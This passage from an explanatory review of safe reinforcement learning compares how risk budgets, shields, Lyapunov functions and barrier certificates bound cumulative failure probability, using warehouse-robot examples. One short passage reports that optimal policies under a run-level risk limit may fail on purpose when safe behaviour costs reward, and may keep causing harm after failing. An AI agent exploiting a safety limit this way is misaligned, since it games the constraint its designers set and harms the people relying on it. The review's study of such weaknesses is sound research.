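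The regret bound for SUCBVI comes from the paper's theorem; the bound in the abstract is √H times larger. Both step-wise violation bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero while the total may keep rising. Xiong and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in general, because any algorithm with reasonably low regret on every problem has an expected violation of at least order √(SHK) on some problem.

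Violations can grow far more slowly if every unsafe cost exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap g. The √(SHK) in the bound for SUCBVI then becomes S/g, and the H√(SAK) in the bound for SVAE becomes SAH/g, so neither bound depends on the number of episodes, except through logarithmic factors. Every unsafe step adds at least g to the total violation, so the number of episodes with an unsafe step is at most that total divided by g. The share of unsafe episodes therefore tends to zero as training continues.

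However, the remaining term, S²AH², is large. It covers episodes in which an action leads to a state that the agent has never seen it lead to. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each time it may spoil the rest of an episode of H steps. With 100 states, five actions and 1,000 steps per episode, the term is 50 billion steps, or 50 million shifts. The algorithms may perform much better, but the theorems alone guarantee little for a deployment of realistic length.

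Zuo and colleagues also measure how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions in a particular problem. If an action's mean cost exceeds the threshold by g, recognising it takes on the order of 1/g² trials, or 100 for a gap of 0.1. If the action is itself harmless but leads with probability p to a state with no safe way onward, the agent has to reach that state first, which divides the number of trials by p. For example, if a trap takes 100 trials to recognise and the agent falls into it once in 10,000 attempts, the agent needs about a million trials. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that grows with this difficulty, so a better algorithm cannot remove the dependence entirely.

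On the other hand, a safety constraint can make learning easier. If it excludes actions with unpredictable outcomes, the total reward varies less under the remaining policies, and the agent needs fewer episodes to find the best one. In a given problem where total reward does not vary under any safe policy, SVAE's regret grows logarithmically with the number of episodes instead of with their square root.

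How a step-wise constraint affects cumulative risk depends on the cost and the threshold. If the cost is the probability that an action causes a collision, Zuo and colleagues' constraint is a hazard limit with ε = τ, so risk can still add up over a shift even if the agent never violates the constraint.

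## How can a total risk budget be spent over many steps?

A constant hazard limit lets risk add up because each step adds its own allowance. A designer can avoid this by first fixing the total Δ as a risk budget shared by all steps. Either the designer sets each step's share before the run, or the agent tracks what remains and decides each share as it goes.

### Dividing the budget in advance

By Boole's inequality, the total risk stays within Δ as long as the steps' shares sum to at most Δ, so the shares can be unequal. Earlier planners gave every step the same share, which Ono and colleagues consider needlessly conservative. In their approach, risk allocation, the planner chooses the shares together with the route, so it can take more risk where doing so saves time or fuel.

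Suppose the warehouse robot has a risk budget of 1% for 1,000 steps. At ten of those steps it passes the corner of a rack, where keeping its distance slows it down. At the other 990 it has plenty of room. Its position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If every step gets an equal share of 0.001%, the robot has to plan a margin of 85 cm at each one. If it instead keeps 1.2 m away wherever there is room, the 990 easy steps together use only about 0.0001%. Each of the ten steps at the corner can then have a share of almost 0.1%, which reduces the margin there to 62 cm. This reduction is modest for a share a hundred times larger, because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution, but it may be enough to let the robot use a narrow passage.

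With a fixed schedule and no obstacles, risk allocation produces a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Obstacles make the problem non-convex, so the planner splits it into convex subproblems and searches among them. The method assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed disturbances.

An endless run needs infinitely many shares with a finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, suggest the schedule

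ε_t = 6Δ / (π²t²),

with steps counted from 1. The shares sum to Δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With Δ = 1%, the first step may carry a risk of 0.61%, and the first ten steps use up 94% of the budget. Step 1,000 may carry only about 6 × 10⁻⁹, some 1,600 times less than an equal share of the same budget over 1,000 steps.

Other schedules shrink more slowly at first. For example, the designer could apply the formula to shifts instead of steps and divide each shift's share equally among its 1,000 steps. A step in the hundredth shift is then allowed a risk of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, a thousand times more than under the original schedule, while the first step is allowed a thousand times less. But the shares in any schedule with a finite sum tend to zero, so the robot that has to stay near the centre of its aisle cannot follow such a schedule forever. Even with perfect aim, its risk is about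 six in ten million at each step, and its share under the original schedule falls below that after about 100 steps.

### Thresholds with a backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli use such shares in a shield, also called RECREG, which pairs a task policy with a backup policy, much as Recovery RL does. The backup policy learns to minimize the probability of failure. When the task policy proposes an action at step t, the shield calculates the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes that action and the backup policy controls every later step. The shield allows the action if this probability is below ε_t, and otherwise the backup policy acts. This is limit (d) with the backup policy as the assumed continuation, except that the thresholds sum to a fixed total.

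RECREG also covers rules that depend on the past. In one version of the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. RECREG adds the status of this rule to the state, so breaking the rule means reaching a forbidden state.

The main theorem assumes that the backup policy's risk from the start of the run is below Δ and that the thresholds sum to at most Δ. It concludes that run-level risk is at most Δ, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof considers the last step t at which the task policy acts. From then on the backup policy acts, so the remaining risk is below ε_t. To bound the risk before t, the proof adds up the thresholds of the earlier steps. This sum omits part of the risk at steps where the backup policy acted, because the shield never tests the backup policy against the threshold.

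A two-step example shows that the theorem fails as stated. Let Δ be 10% and both thresholds 5%. At the first step, the task policy proposes an action that would certainly cause failure, so the backup policy acts instead, with a 9% risk. At the second step, the backup policy would be harmless, but the task policy proposes an action with a 4.9% risk, which is allowed because it is below the threshold. Both assumptions hold, since the backup policy's own risk from the start is 9% and the thresholds sum to 10%. Yet the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 13.5%, which exceeds Δ.

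A weaker bound does hold. Let B be the probability of eventual failure if the backup policy takes over now. While the backup policy acts, B stays the same on average, and an allowed action at step t raises it by at most ε_t. Therefore

run-level risk ≤ B at the start + ε₁ + ε₂ + …,

which is less than 2Δ under the theorem's assumptions. A designer who wants a limit of Δ can require this whole sum to stay within Δ, for example by halving the thresholds and using a backup policy with a risk of at most Δ/2. If the backup policy never fails, the original theorem is correct.

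The check can also be far too strict, because it compares the whole remaining risk with a single step's share. The robot with two shortcuts faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the crossing. If the designer divides a budget of 20% equally among the two shortcuts and the crossing, each threshold is 6.7%. Even the detours carry a 10% risk because they lead to the crossing, so the shield rejects every proposal. The robot takes no shortcut, although the budget has room for one. A check on the excess over B would count the crossing only once, leaving 10% to divide, which is enough for one shortcut with an excess risk of 9%.

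RECREG can use known transition probabilities, probabilities estimated from experience, or a learned critic without a model. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee for the estimated version that requires visiting every state-action pair a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² times the number of states. Here H is the number of steps the check looks ahead, and ε′ must be smaller than the threshold. With H = 1,000 and an equal share of 0.00001 as the threshold, (H/ε′)² alone exceeds 10¹⁶. Under the schedule for endless runs, the required data grows without limit.

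The shield did much better in experiments than these figures suggest. On small simulated tasks with ten training runs each, the final policies reached the intended safety probability in almost all cases, and most shortfalls occurred in larger problems. CPO, Recovery RL and the other methods compared were less consistent. However, the results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out earlier failures.

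### Counting each failed run once

Boole's inequality adds up the risk at each step, so a run that stays unsafe for several steps is counted several times. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this makes a planner choose the more dangerous of two policies with the same objective value. The first policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps, and if it does, it stays unsafe. The second has a 20% chance of being unsafe, but only at the last step. The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. A planner that penalises every unsafe step therefore chooses the second, however high the penalty, although its runs are twice as likely to become unsafe.

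Run-level risk depends on the whole trajectory, which normally rules out dynamic programming, the method of working backwards from the last step. Adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has already failed solves this, because the final state alone then shows whether the run was safe. The planner can apply a penalty λ once per failed run and find the best policy for that penalty by dynamic programming. A higher penalty never makes the policy less safe, so the algorithm can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval. If no deterministic policy has exactly the permitted risk, the best policy chooses randomly, with fixed probabilities, between two deterministic policies at the start of each run, one slightly too risky and the other safer than necessary.

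Schmid and colleagues compared this method with one from 2015 that penalises every unsafe step:

| Task | Required safety | Penalty per unsafe step | Penalty per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle near a forbidden area (cost) | 90% | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Vehicle whose cheapest positions are forbidden (cost) | 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| Fishery that must preserve its stock (catch) | 75% | 121.69 | 130.13 |

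In the fishery task, the older method found no solution when it also used Boole's inequality to estimate risk, so its true run-level risk had to be calculated for it. The flag's advantage is largest when the safety target is lenient. In the second vehicle task, with a required safety of 10%, the cost was 1,522 with the flag and 4,113 with the older method. Where perfect safety is attainable, the advantage disappears as the target approaches 100%.

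The optimal policies also show a weakness in the limit, which doesn't count further harm once a run has failed. After failing, the vehicle drives on through the forbidden area, and the fishing policy catches whatever fish remain. When safe behaviour would greatly reduce the reward, a policy may even fail on purpose, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies may be "controversial" in many applications.

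*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) leaves the cost of failed runs out of what the planner minimises, because the battery charge a drone saves is useless if it crashes. In the paper's simplest example, an agent makes one decision. Doing nothing costs 0 and always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer requires a success rate of 25%. Under the usual objective, the best policy tries only half the time and succeeds in exactly 25% of runs. If only successful runs count, always trying is just as good, since every successful run costs 1, and the success rate can rise to 50%.

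In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The usual policy gave up on some deliveries and took a long, safe route on the others. The new objective lowered the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. The planner has to include both the accumulated cost and the flag in the state, which makes the problem larger. The new objective removes the incentive to fail deliberately, but the limit still permits failure in 40% of runs.

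### Carrying the balance forward

Shares of the risk budget that are fixed in advance do not adjust to what happens during a run. If the robot finds the first aisle empty and takes no risk there, the share for that aisle is lost. An agent that carries the remaining budget in its state can use that share later.

A risk budget is easy to spend over many steps when it is a total cost that must never exceed a limit. The agent subtracts each cost from its remaining budget, as in Wachi and colleagues' update. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes Sauté RL, a 2022 method that adds the remaining budget to the state and uses it to reshape the reward. For example, a robot with 30 permitted close passes could receive a large penalty whenever its remaining budget falls below zero. It can then learn to enter a crowded aisle with 25 passes left and to avoid it with two left.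 But a finite penalty doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within budget, because the best policy will overspend if doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

A hard budget, which every run must stay within, is stricter than a limit on the average cost. In an example from *PROSH*, the expected cost may be at most 0.5, and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of them leads to a total cost above 0.5, so a method that enforces a hard budget cannot find this policy. Excluding the policy is correct if the designer needs the limit to hold in every run, but if the limit applies only to the average, the agent loses reward unnecessarily.

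A budget for the probability of failure needs a different rule, because an agent never observes the risk it has taken, only whether it failed. Suppose the agent has a balance b and takes an action that causes immediate failure with probability p. The total risk stays within b if the average remaining risk among the surviving runs is at most

b′ = (b − p) / (1 − p).

The robot with two shortcuts starts with a balance of 0.2. If it survives the first shortcut, it has 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, left. The second shortcut has a risk of 0.19, including the crossing, so a check against the balance blocks it.

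Control engineers call a limit that covers a whole run a mission-wide constraint. If the limit is 1%, a model predictive controller that has survived after using half its budget has only about 0.5% left for all the remaining steps, rather than a fresh 1% with every new plan. Schmid and colleagues (2023) mention a dynamic-programming method by Wang and Gros for such constraints, which is hard to compute because it adds a whole function to the state. Model predictive control more often uses a separate limit for each time step. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to its use for endless runs, in which the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions.

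Goodall and Belardinelli propose the same update as a less conservative alternative to equal shares, using the balance as the threshold for the next action. They warn against subtracting an action's whole future risk from the balance, because that would count the risk of the crossing more than once. However, their theorem does not cover the balance rule. If the actions carry no immediate risk, the threshold stays at Δ, so over many steps the thresholds sum to far more than Δ.

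The rule can break the limit when chance decides how dangerous the next state is. Suppose the robot has a balance of 10% and considers taking a lift, which leads to a crowded aisle or an empty one with equal probability. Even the backup policy has a 19% risk in the crowded aisle, but it has none in the empty aisle. The average is 9.5%, so the check allows the lift. The ride is harmless, so the balance is still 10% afterward. In the crowded aisle, no action passes the check, and the robot follows the backup policy with its 19% risk. In the empty aisle, the robot may take an action with a 9% risk. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 14%. The check allowed the lift only because it counted the empty aisle as harmless, but the robot then took a risk there too.

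### A separate allowance for every outcome

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this error by making the agent divide its allowance among the possible outcomes before it knows which one will occur. Each state carries a number q, the highest probability of eventual failure that the agent may still run from there. With every action, the agent names an allowance for each state that might follow, subject to two conditions:

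1. Weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, the allowances average to no more than q.
2. No state receives less than the lowest probability of failure achievable from it.

In the lift example, the crowded aisle needs an allowance of at least 19%. With a total of 10%, the empty aisle can then have at most 1%, so the robot can no longer always take the 9%-risk action there. It can take that action with probability 1/9, which brings the total to exactly 10%.

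The average allowance starts at Δ and never rises. The second condition requires an allowance of 1 in any state where the agent has failed, and no allowance is negative, so the share of runs that have failed can't exceed Δ at any time. The second condition also ensures that the agent never gets stuck, because its allowance always covers at least the safest action.

In the example with two shortcuts, the robot starts with a risk allowance of 20%. If it takes the first shortcut, it has a 10% chance of colliding. It must assign an allowance of 100% to that outcome, which leaves an allowance of 11.1% if it survives. The second shortcut needs 19%, so the robot can take it with a probability of 12.3% and the detour otherwise, for a total risk of exactly 20%. If the robot takes the first detour instead, it keeps the full 20% and can always take the second shortcut.

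The same step resolves the dilemma that Heck and colleagues proved for shields, which have to guess what the agent would have done elsewhere, whereas here the agent commits in advance. In their example with a 50% limit, the agent can assign 100% risk to the left aisle and none to the right, or 50% to each, but it cannot assign enough to drive fast in both.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under these conditions is also the best of all policies that meet the limit, if the lowest achievable failure probabilities are exact. In practice, a computer approximates these probabilities from above, because an underestimate could lead to allowances that no policy can keep. If some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, the reward approaches the optimum as the approximation improves. The method needs the transition probabilities, but only for the parts of the environment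 that affect safety. In a Pac-Man game, the calculation could ignore the coins but still covered more than 100,000 states.

On six simulated tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training. CPO and a method based on Lagrange multipliers also appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. The shield slowed learning most where the shortest route led through lava and the agent had to find a bridge or a way around.

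An agent that names a number for every possible next state has many more choices to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with RECREG on four tasks, giving both the exact transition probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | Probabilistic shield: reward | Probabilistic shield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
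| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Coloured zones with bombs | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward on all four. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported uncertainty, so both shortfalls may be noise. The probabilistic shield's proof rules out a real shortfall, but one is possible for RECREG whenever its backup policy carries some risk of its own.

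### When the transition probabilities are unknown

ProSh, the method in *PROSH*, needs no model of the environment. Its allowances limit expected discounted cost, which equals the probability of failure if only the first failure has a cost, that cost is 1, and there is no discounting. Without transition probabilities, the agent can't check whether the allowances for different outcomes have the right average. ProSh therefore sets the allowance for each possible next state to that state's estimated minimum cost plus a surplus that is the same for every state.

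A learned critic estimates Q_b(s, a), the lowest expected cost achievable after action a in state s. If the agent assigns an allowance y to the action, the surplus is y − Q_b(s, a). Leaving discounting aside, the next state s′ receives

x′ = y − Q_b(s, a) + the lowest Q_b at s′.

For the lift with the crowded and the empty aisle, the minimum is 9.5%, so an allowance of 10% leaves a surplus of 0.5%. The crowded aisle gets an allowance of 19.5% and the empty one gets 0.5%, which average to 10%. The agent doesn't need the probability of each aisle, because the critic's estimate for the lift already includes it.

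The shield then checks the agent's proposal, which gives a probability and an allowance for each action. It raises any allowance that is below the critic's minimum and calculates the average. If the average is within the balance, the proposal passes unchanged. If not, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the balance. If the balance is below even that action's estimated cost, the agent takes only that action.

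Giving every outcome an equal surplus can earn less than the best division of the budget. In Heck and colleagues' example with the 50% limit, suppose fast driving earns 10 in the left aisle and 1 in the right. The best plan assigns the whole budget to the left aisle and earns 5 on average. ProSh gives each aisle 50%, so the robot can drive fast only half the time in either and earns 2.75 on average. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh preserves the optimum in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome and the budget doesn't need to be divided.

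They also bound the expected cost during training, with a margin that depends only on the accuracy of the critic. Its size follows from the way errors add up. Suppose the critic's errors raise the average allowance of the next state by at most Δ_b at every step. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted cost then exceeds the budget by at most

γΔ_b + γ²Δ_b + γ³Δ_b + … = γΔ_b / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and Δ_b = 0.01, the excess can reach 0.99. If a collision ends the run and has a cost of 1, a 1% limit then guarantees nothing. To keep the excess to 1%, Δ_b must be at most about 0.0001. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report far fewer cost violations with ProSh in their experiments, even early in training. But a designer cannot determine Δ_b from the critic's estimates, because measuring the error requires the transition probabilities, which the method was meant to avoid needing.

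## Which local conditions do guarantee a bound on the whole run?

In the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, every state has an allowance that equals 1 once the agent has failed and never rises on average. The allowance at the start therefore bounds the risk of the whole run, however many steps it has. More generally, if a function of the state summarises future harm and a check at each step stops it from rising on average, its starting value limits the harm of the whole run.

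### Lyapunov functions for expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to the ordinary CMDP limit E[C] ≤ β. They borrow the term Lyapunov function from control theory, where it describes an energy-like quantity that a stable system keeps losing. Here L(s) is an upper estimate of the cost still to come from state s. It is never negative, it is zero when the run is over, and it meets two conditions:

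1. In every state s, L(s) ≥ c(s) + E[L(s′)], where s′ is the next state under the agent's policy.
2. At the start, L(s₀) ≤ β.

By the first condition, the cost of each step is at most the expected fall in L over that step. When these falls are added up over a run, all the intermediate values cancel:

E[C] ≤ L(s₀) − E[L(s_T)] ≤ L(s₀) ≤ β.

The agent can check the first condition using only its current state. The condition is also linear in the policy's action probabilities, so an algorithm can impose it state by state while maximising reward.

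The robot with two shortcuts shows how this differs from a δ-shield. The robot's total risk is limited to 0.2, and the crossing carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The designer can set L to 0.2 at the first shortcut and 0.1 at the crossing, and must then choose its value L₂ at the second shortcut. The first shortcut passes the check only if 0.1 + 0.9 × L₂ is at most 0.2, which means L₂ can be at most about 0.11. The second passes only if L₂ is at least 0.19, so no value of L₂ lets both shortcuts pass.

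| L₂ | How often the robot may take the first shortcut | How often it may take the second | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | always | never | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 59% of the time | 56% of the time | 0.20 |
| 0.19 | 12% of the time | always | 0.20 |

Every choice of L₂ keeps the robot within its limit, and the value determines where the robot may take risks. A δ-shield has no such number to set, so it treats both shortcuts alike. But a fixed L does not let the robot use later the risk it avoided earlier. With L₂ = 0.10, the robot may not take the second shortcut even if it chose the first detour.

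Chow and colleagues find a suitable L by starting from a baseline policy that meets the limit. The baseline's expected future cost is a valid Lyapunov function. If the baseline averages five close passes per shift and the limit is ten, this function starts at 5 and leaves half the budget unused, so they add a small auxiliary cost to every step. Adding 0.005 per step over 1,000 steps raises L at the start to 10. At each step, the new policy may then choose actions whose expected next L is up to 0.005 higher than the baseline's.

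Any policy that passes this check is safe, but the best safe policy may not pass it. Chow and colleagues prove that the best safe policy passes if the baseline is close enough to it. For the shift with 1,000 steps, their condition requires the two policies' action probabilities to differ by no more than about 2.5 in a million in any state. Their optimality theorem therefore applies almost only to baselines that are already nearly optimal. The safety guarantee requires only a valid L.

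### Certificates for run-level risk

For run-level risk, the counterpart of L is a supermartingale certificate. It is a function V of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failed state, and does not rise on average from any safe state:

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s).

If such a function exists, the probability that the run ever fails is at most V(s₀). This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at v ever reaches λ is at most v/λ.

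The proof uses a quantity that equals V until the run first fails, then stays fixed at its value at that failure. Its average over runs never rises, so after T steps the average is at most V(s₀). As with the shield's allowances, the quantity is at least 1 in failed runs and at least 0 in the others, so the share of failed runs is also at most V(s₀) for any T.

For a fixed policy, the smallest certificate is the probability of eventual failure. A larger function that meets the conditions is also a certificate, so a designer can bound the risk without calculating it exactly.

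Suppose the warehouse robot drives alongside a rack and its distance from the rack is x cells of 10 cm. At each step, it moves one cell towards the rack with probability 0.4 and one cell away with probability 0.6. It hits the rack when x reaches 0. Take V(x) = (2/3)^x, which is 1 at the rack. After one step from x, its average is

0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (2/3)^x × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^x,

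so V does not rise on average. A robot that starts ten cells from the rack has a probability of at most (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, of ever hitting it.

A fixed hazard limit could not give this result. The hazard is 40% when the robot is one cell from the rack and zero elsewhere, so the limit would have to be at least 40%. The product formula would then allow a risk of 99.4% over ten steps. The certificate gives a useful bound because it accounts for how rarely the robot gets that close.

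A less accurate function still gives a valid bound, though a weaker one, if it meets the condition. With V(x) = 0.8^x, the average after one step is 0.98 times the present value, so the condition holds and the bound at ten cells is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. With V(x) = 0.6^x, the average rises by about 2.7% per step, so the condition fails and there is no guarantee. The value at ten cells, 0.6%, is below the true risk.

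### When the function may rise a little

Many systems have no useful certificate of this kind. The robot that must stay near the centre of its aisle despite normally distributed errors is certain to leave it eventually, so V would have to be at least 1 everywhere. A weaker condition still gives a bound over a finite run. If V may rise by at most c per step on average, then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ V(s₀) + cT.

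This follows from applying the earlier proof to V(sₜ) + c(T − t), the sum of V and the allowance for the remaining steps. The proof applies because this sum never rises on average and is at least 1 at any failure before the end.

A constant hazard limit is the crudest case. If V is 0 in every safe state and 1 after a failure, its average rise at each step equals the hazard. Setting c = ε gives a bound of Tε, the same bound that Boole's inequality gives.

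A more informative V can reduce c. Suppose the robot starts 100 cells from the rack and no longer steers away, so it is equally likely to move towards or away from the rack at each step. Let V(x) = (1 − x/100)² up to 100 cells from the rack and 0 beyond. V is 1 at the rack and 0 at the start, and its expected increase is at most 1/10,000 per step. The risk over 1,000 steps is therefore at most 10%, even though the robot has a 50% chance of hitting the rack on its next step when it is in the adjacent cell. The bound is loose, since the true risk is about 0.16%. Over 10,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, while the true risk is about 32%.

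### A barrier condition that promised too much

Control engineers often work in continuous time, where the drift, or average rate of change, replaces the average change over one step. They describe the safe region with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Without noise, a system that starts inside the region stays there if h never falls at a rate greater than its current value. This local condition keeps h at time t at or above h(0) × e^(−t), which is always positive.

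Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this condition to systems with noise by applying it to the drift:

drift of h ≥ −h whenever h is positive.

Clark's theorem stated that a controller that always meets this condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability 1. The result was attractive because it seemed to remove cumulative risk without unlimited control forces, and at least five later papers relied on it.

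The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes it with a simple example that has no control, Brownian motion, which is the continuous-time version of a fair random walk. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The drift of x is zero, which is greater than −x whenever x is positive, so the condition always holds. But after time t, the position is normally distributed with variance t, so it can fall below zero. Starting from x = 1, the probability of having left the safe region is 32% by t = 1 and 92% by t = 100, and it tends to 100%.

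The condition controls only the average of h, which can stay positive while most individual runs fail. The error in the proof lies in how it divides time. Clark splits time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a fixed level, and proves an inequality on each interval in turn. The argument covers all of time only if the crossing times grow without bound. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period, however short. As So and colleagues show, all the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

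A much weaker statement does follow from the condition. Suppose h cannot exceed some value H. The condition implies that e^t × h does not fall on average, as long as the system has not failed. At time T, this quantity is at most e^T × H in runs that have survived and zero in those that have failed, so

P(safe until time T) ≥ (h₀/H) × e^(−T),

where h₀ is the value at the start. Starting from h₀ = H, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% at T = 0.01, 37% at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 5. This is the survival curve of a constant hazard of 1 per unit of time. The local condition therefore lets risk accumulate just as a hazard limit does.

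### What certainty requires

Another theorem by Clark still holds, although So and colleagues had to replace its proof. It uses a reciprocal barrier B, such as 1/h, which tends to infinity at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the drift of B never exceeds a constant c. Then B/K is a certificate that may rise at a rate of c/K, and the probability that B reaches K by time t is at most (B₀ + ct)/K, where B₀ is the initial value of B. This bound tends to zero as K grows, and the state cannot leave the safe region unless B passes every K, so the probability of leaving by any finite time is zero.

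This certainty requires very strong control. With B = 1/h, the condition becomes

drift of h ≥ σ²/h − (a term that vanishes at the edge),

where σ measures the noise in h. If σ is 1 and distances are in metres, the controller has to push the system away from the edge at about 1 metre per second from a distance of one metre, 100 from one centimetre and 1,000 from one millimetre. No real motor can do this. In practice, the theorem confirms that a machine with limited force cannot rule out failure when this kind of noise acts on it right up to the edge.

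Even a push that grows without limit near the edge may not keep the system from reaching it. So and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how fast the ratio of drift to σ² grows near the edge. If the ratio grows like 1/√h, the push still becomes infinite, but the system reaches the edge with positive probability. If it grows like γ/h with γ at least 1/2, the system never reaches the edge. The condition with B = 1/h requires γ = 1 near the edge, about twice the minimum.

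### Controlling the long-term probability

A barrier function based on distance says little about future risk. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with the long-term probability of safety itself, an approach they call probabilistic invariance. Let F(s) be the probability that the system stays in the safe region from now until a chosen horizon. For a permitted risk Δ and a positive constant a, their controller must meet the condition

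drift of F ≥ −a × (F − (1 − Δ)).

F may fall while it is above its target of 1 − Δ, must not fall on average when it is at the target, and must recover when it is below. The controller checks only the immediate change in F, but F already accounts for the distant future. If the control input enters the system's equations linearly, the condition is linear too, so the controller can quickly find a permitted action.

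Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above the target and the controller always meets the condition, the average of F stays at or above the target. The condition makes the average rise whenever it is below the target, so the average cannot cross from above to below.

With a = 0 and a horizon that ends at a fixed time, the condition makes 1 − F a supermartingale certificate. Because 1 − F equals 1 outside the safe region and does not rise on average, Ville's inequality bounds the risk up to the end of the run by the starting value of 1 − F. This holds even if the agent later behaves differently from what F assumes. The condition caps the total because it applies to the change in F and counts every loss, whereas a threshold on F itself would be a form of limit (d), which does not cap the total.

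When a is positive, the assumption that the controller always meets the condition is strong. Once the system has left the safe region, F is zero there and in all neighbouring states, so the drift of F is zero whatever the controller does. The condition requires a positive drift, so no action can meet it, and the theorem cannot cover runs that leave the safe region.

The lift that made the balance rule fail is also a problem here. If F is at best 81% in the crowded aisle, no action there can bring it up to the 90% target, while in the empty aisle the controller may let F fall towards 90%. The average can then drop to 85.5%.

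### Comparison with ordinary barrier functions

Wang and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated system with one state variable x, which had to stay at or above 1. It started at 3, and the target was a 90% probability of staying safe for the next ten units of time. In the hardest test, each controller always took the riskiest action its rule allowed. The new rule kept the average of F close to 0.9. Three existing rules, including the ordinary stochastic barrier condition, did not keep it high.

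The ordinary condition in this test is the same as Clark's. Under the riskiest action it permits, the distance to the edge shrinks on average at a rate equal to that distance. With the noise in the test, the system then has a calculated 58% chance of leaving the safe region within one unit of time, and about 0.005% of runs stay inside it for ten units.

A second test added a trap below x = 1.5, where the controls stop working and the system drifts into the unsafe region, although 1.5 itself is safe. The existing rules, which consider only the next moment, ended with a safety probability of 0. The new rule kept it at about 0.8, still below the target of 0.9, perhaps because no action can influence F inside the trap, so the controller cannot meet the condition there.

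These figures cover a ten-unit time window that moves forward with the system, so risk still adds up over a longer run, as it does with a model predictive controller's planning horizon. To bound risk over the whole run, a designer has to define F over all the remaining time.

The designer has to do most of the computation before the run, calculating F for every state the system might reach. Wang and colleagues estimate it from simulated trajectories, using 10,000 for each estimate in their tests. At F = 0.9, this gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But if the permitted risk were one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain one failure on average, and often none. The condition also depends on how F varies between neighbouring states, and small errors in F can cause large errors in its slope.

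Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, an earlier version of the work, that F satisfies known differential equations relating its values in neighbouring states and over different horizons. Combining these equations with simulation makes the estimates more accurate. The later version can also reuse one controller's trajectories to estimate F for another, by giving more weight to trajectories that the second controller would have been more likely to produce.

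If F assumes the agent continues with its current policy, every policy update during training changes F. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating F for either a fixed reference controller or the safest possible one. The safety rule then stays the same while the agent learns, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can treat it as part of the environment.

### Learning the certificate

For a system with many continuous variables, nobody can write down V by hand. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, represent both the policy and the certificate as neural networks. The task is to reach a target region with probability at least p without entering an unsafe region first. Their certificate has four properties:

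1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every possible starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step, as long as it is no higher than 1/(1 − p).

The first three properties are the same as those of the certificate for run-level risk, apart from the scale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever grows from 1 to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. The fourth property also rules out runs that continue forever without arriving, because V cannot keep falling by a fixed amount without becoming negative.

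Suppose the robot beside the rack starts ten cells away and its target is 20 cells away. The function (2/3)^x stays level on average, so it bounds the risk but does not prove that the robot arrives. The function 0.8^x falls by an average of 2% per step. When scaled to equal 1 at the start, it falls by an average of at least 0.0027 per step before the robot reaches the target. This guarantees that the robot reaches the target without a collision at least 89.3% of the time, and that the run takes at most about 370 steps on average. The true figures are 98.3% and 48 steps.

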